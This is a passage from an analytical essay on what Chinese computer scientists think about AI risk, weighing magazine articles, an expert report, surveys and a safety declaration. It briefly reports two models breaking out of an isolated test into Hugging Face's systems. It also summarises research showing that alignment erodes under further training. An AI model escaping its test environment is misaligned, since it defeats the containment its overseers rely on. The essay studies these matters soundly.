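The magazine's themed features give safety less room than this meeting did. The features in the July and October 2025 issues dealt with basic software for AI and with memory chips. Other Xiuhu reports follow the same format as the one on embodied AI but have different concerns. The seventh meeting, on open source, covered software supply chains, ways of measuring open-source projects, turning university research into open-source software, and training. Its participants hoped China would move from joining open-source projects to leading them, which resembles the later call for a stronger Chinese voice abroad.

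*Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution of Higher Education* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2025) reports on the 27th meeting, where participants discussed AI degrees, dual degrees combining AI with another subject, general AI courses for all students, and AI in teaching. They urged universities and their industrial partners to bring AI into the whole education system. This supports the embodied AI group's request for more interdisciplinary training, but the abstract presents AI as something to adopt and mentions no risks.

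*Towards the Real World* (Hu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), an April article on embodied AI, is a closer comparison. It draws on a forum in Xi'an run by YOCSEF, CCF's forum for younger computer scientists, and offers researchers and industry guidance on building general-purpose robots. Like the Xiuhu participants, Hu, Wang and Zhang favour a hierarchy of decision-making, and they worry that robots trained in simulation do badly in real surroundings. But their abstract treats this failure as an obstacle to deployment and never mentions safety. The two groups may well be describing the same falls and collisions, but engineers who think of these mainly as a performance problem will probably accept a lower standard than those who think of them as a cause of injury.

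The magazine's most direct challenge to the Xiuhu consensus comes from research on language models. In *The Elasticity Alignment Mechanism of the Language Models*, Chen, Wang and Ji (2026), with co-author Yang Yaodong, asked whether alignment changes a model deeply or only on the surface. They trained aligned models further and found that they tended to spring back towards the behaviour learned in pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once a model was close to its old behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data.

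They explain this theoretically by treating a language model as a way of compressing data, and derive that further training damages alignment far more than what the model learned in pre-training, potentially by orders of magnitude. Roughly, this is because the pre-training data are so much larger than the alignment data that they influence the model much more strongly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the field needs to deal with this elasticity, which is mainly a job for the people who develop and align models.

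This supports the Xiuhu participants' worry about models on devices, though more strongly for some modifications than others. Zhu had singled out the security of adapters, small add-on modules that fit a large model to a particular use. Companies usually train adapters on new data, which is close to what Chen and colleagues tested. Pruning and quantisation can be done without new training, so their effect on alignment is a separate question.

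The finding also makes internal safety harder to achieve than the Xiuhu report suggests. A robot maker that buys an aligned model and adapts it to a warehouse or a hospital can't assume it is still aligned. The company would have to test the version that runs in the robot, and retest it after every update that involves further training.

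## How far the magazine represents Chinese expert opinion

Zhou Zhihua wanted serious researchers to leave strong AI alone, and Li Guojie thinks general AI is the wrong main goal. Both are eminent, but neither can speak for CCF's 100,000 members. Finding out how common their views are would require asking many Chinese researchers the same questions. Zeng and Sun have come closest to this, with a survey they ran in 2021 and published in March 2023.

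### The strong AI survey

Zeng and Sun defined strong AI as a system that matches or surpasses people at every task, whether or not it is conscious. They asked 13 questions, including whether strong AI is achievable, whether anyone should develop it, when it might arrive and whether it poses an existential risk. They received 1,049 questionnaires between May and July 2021 and kept 1,032.

Only 29% of the respondents worked in AI, split almost evenly between scholars and developers. Another 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other occupations. The respondents included 63 experts who held fellowships or other honours from CCF, two other Chinese societies or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Those bodies had invited them to take part.

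| Question | All respondents | Honoured experts | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is strong AI achievable? | Most say yes | 81% yes | Over 76% yes among people in AI, similar elsewhere |
| Should people develop it? | 77% yes | 79% yes | Lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 64% |
| Does it pose an existential risk? | 68% yes | 72% yes | Higher outside AI than within it |
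| Can it coexist harmoniously with people? | 69% yes | 69% yes | Slightly lower in the humanities and social sciences |
| Are people willing to coexist with it? | 69% yes | 76% yes | Slightly lower in the humanities and social sciences |

Most respondents thought strong AI was an existential risk, and most also favoured developing it. The experts' percentages correspond to 49 out of 62 in favour of developing it and 44 out of 61 who saw a risk to human existence, so at least 30 of the 63 must have held both views. That puts them closer to Huang Tiejun, who wanted to prepare for strong AI, than to Zhou. Li's position is harder to compare with theirs because the survey didn't ask whether strong AI should be the main goal. Someone who agrees with Li's August 2026 essay could have answered yes to developing it.

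In the results on timing, 89% of respondents picked a date for strong AI, including an open-ended "after 2120", and the most popular choice was 2050. One of the key findings seems to suggest, wrongly, that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120. Zeng and Sun compare the 89% with a foreign survey's date of 2109 and suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later. The 89% can't support that, because it is a total that includes the open-ended answer.

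The sampling is a bigger weakness. Zeng and Sun spread the questionnaire through WeChat Moments, where users post to their own contacts, and through groups of friends. Someone who considers strong AI a fantasy has little reason to answer 13 questions about it. Huang took part in the early discussions and helped to reach the organisations that invited the experts. Zeng and Sun don't say how many experts those organisations approached. The four-point gap between the experts and everyone else on existential risk amounts to about two people.

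The survey is also old, having closed 16 months before ChatGPT came out. It is decent evidence that concern about human survival was already common among Chinese scientists interested in strong AI, but not much help in estimating how many of them are worried now.

### Newer surveys

There seems to be no newer published survey of Chinese AI researchers alone. The nearest substitute is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 researchers worldwide in the summer of 2024. Of those who named a country, 8%, or about 300 people, worked in China. The questionnaire was only in English, and the team recruited people who had posted papers in English, so the survey presumably missed many of the Chinese scientists who read CCCF.

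Only 3% of the respondents named existential risk as their top worry. This is consistent with the 68% in China, because a person can think strong AI might wipe out humanity and still worry more about fraud this year. Asking for a single top worry also produces low figures for every answer, and even the most common one, malicious use, got only 11%.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an international society based in the United States. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. Li's goal of "trustworthy and usable AI" would have been mainstream among them, so his essay doesn't need a specifically Chinese explanation.

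Other studies suggest that Chinese respondents are fairly optimistic about AI's effects. A 2023 comparison by Di, described in the research review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), found that American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners saw big data and AI as a way to narrow income gaps between regions. In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) found that 80% of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities expected AI to do more good than harm.

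*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Without a breakdown by country, this result doesn't establish what Chinese researchers want.

### What Chinese scientists say elsewhere

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two prominent Tsinghua scientists, signed a declaration in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Yao, a Turing Award winner, heads Tsinghua's College of AI, and Zhang is the founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. They signed at the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which they started in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their signatures therefore show what some of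 China's most engaged scientists think, and were never meant to represent other Chinese scientists.

Zhang's institute (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026) published the declaration in Chinese and English. The signatories expect people with very few resources to gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year, and think biological misuse will follow more slowly. Near the end of the declaration, they mention loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI as one of the broader risks ahead.

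The signatories want governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous abilities in cyberspace. A model that crossed one would need testing before release, and its release might be delayed. They want a legal compact for this because they don't trust voluntary promises alone. They think delay matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. The Xiuhu recommendations on embodied AI include test standards but no rule for holding a product back.

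The China Association for Science and Technology held its forum on AI ethics in Beijing in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test. The models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026) quotes two speakers from the forum. Chen Xiaoping, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, described risks to production, public safety and people's livelihoods, and said society's poor understanding of AI makes them all worse. Chen thought that connecting opaque models to agents that can act would make production accidents a constant risk and make it unclear who is responsible. Chen proposed adapting generative models to a particular field, training them on labelled data and having people check the results where necessary, an approach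 that would suit Li's bounded intelligence.

The other speaker was Zeng Yi, the survey's lead author, now at Renmin University. Zeng's team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and seen fewer than 30 of them in large models. Zeng concluded that many risks have yet to surface. Some of these behaviours may never appear in models, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

| Risk | London declaration | July 2026 forum | CCCF essays and Xiuhu report |
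|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Most urgent, especially on infrastructure | Infrastructure failure, cause unspecified | Attacks on robots, factories and supply chains |
| Biological misuse | Yes | No | Not in the Xiuhu consensus |
| Loss of control over autonomous AI | Briefly, as a future risk | Hidden bad behaviour in models | Li's February 2026 essay |
| Unemployment or inequality | No | Wider social divisions | Tian Chen's talk |
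| Injuries caused by robots | No | Not specifically | Yes |
| Unclear liability | No | Yes | Yes, as a research question |

Most of these differences follow from what each group met to discuss. A seminar on robots had no particular reason to discuss pathogens, and the London signatories may well worry about unemployment. Still, anyone who relied on the Xiuhu consensus for Chinese expert opinion would miss the concern about biological misuse and learn little about what an attacker could do with a model that isn't part of a robot.

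The same few people are also involved in several of these sources. Zeng ran the survey and spoke at the forum. Huang wrote for CCCF, helped with the survey and chairs one of the bodies that recruited its experts. Agreement among the sources may therefore reflect the views of a small circle of people who know each other rather than a consensus of the profession.

### How to read a public statement

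*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that sensible people in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public, and that some prominent figures repeat messages on instruction, whether they believe them or not. But experts have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership hasn't settled on a view, so an opinion on an open question is better evidence of belief than agreement with an established policy.

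Existential risk now seems to be an acceptable subject. In early 2026 the People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the Party's main newspaper, published an interview in which Zeng said it would be better to slow down slightly than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. Zeng also doubted that training on human feedback, the usual method of alignment, would work on a superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed extracts in English, with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's own.

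In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

Censorship therefore doesn't obviously explain why the Xiuhu consensus leaves out human survival, although the limits may have been tighter when that group met. The limits may also be tighter for some conclusions than for others. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Arguing for better controls fits that view, but arguing that Chinese companies should stop training their best models would not. A shortage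 of essays making the second argument therefore doesn't show that nobody agrees with it.

Authors also have personal motives for what they write. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some experts discuss safety to join a global class of farsighted technical thinkers, particularly those who took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. The Xiuhu participants who called for more research on robot security would benefit from it themselves. None of this makes them wrong, but it is a reason to look at what people do as well as what they say. Zhou Bowen, who complains that safety work lags behind, runs a Shanghai laboratory that produces some of China's best safety research, while Huang's BAAI has produced much less.

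Contributors also change their minds. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, then said in 2025 that the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. Readers could not reliably infer either position from Huang's 2018 essay in CCCF.

Much of the Chinese discussion of AI risk is in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or at events with only Chinese people in the room, and nobody promotes it abroad. This is the best reply to foreigners who suspect that the discussion is a show for their benefit. The argument applies well to CCCF's older essays and the members' newsletter, but less well to *Computing*, which has English abstracts. CCCF's essays are also evidence against the view of Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, who told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected China had no parallel conversation about AI's risks.

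But the argument rules out only one audience. An author writing in Chinese may still want to please officials, attract research money or impress colleagues. The language of an essay also doesn't show how many readers agree with it, or whether any laboratory has changed its plans.

### Who chooses what foreigners read

CCCF's editors and the organisers of the Xiuhu meetings do not try to select a representative sample of Chinese computer scientists. Negotiating an agreed text removes further views, as it removed Tian's warning.

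Foreign readers are also selective about which Chinese views they report. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from Chinese figures who take the danger seriously, including a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has good reason to look for such statements. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, considers talk of doomsday a distraction and points readers to Chinese texts on ideologically pure training data, state security and a Marxist critique of Silicon Valley. Both selections are useful, but they give very different impressions of what worries people in China.

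Even an official translation can change the content. The English version of the London declaration puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a slip, but it shows why important claims need checking in both languages.

### Influence on policy

Chinese academics can affect policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes them as one of the main channels for policy ideas, often as advisers to senior leaders. The paper traces how a group of well-connected experts, including Yao, built the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

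The association mostly represents China abroad, and when Singer and colleagues wrote, it didn't appear set up to test Chinese models. They think the government backs the association largely to take part in global discussions, and that a speech by Xi Jinping suggests its members may be influencing the leadership. They attribute influence to personal connections and institutions. A CCCF author may have both, but that doesn't show that the author's article had any influence.

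Crediting the magazine with influence would require more direct evidence, such as a government document that cites an article or an official who recalls using one. Whether any CCCF article has had such influence remains an open question. A resemblance between an article and a later policy isn't enough. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in AI, so a new subsidy for Chinese robot chips wouldn't show that anyone in government had read the Xiuhu report.
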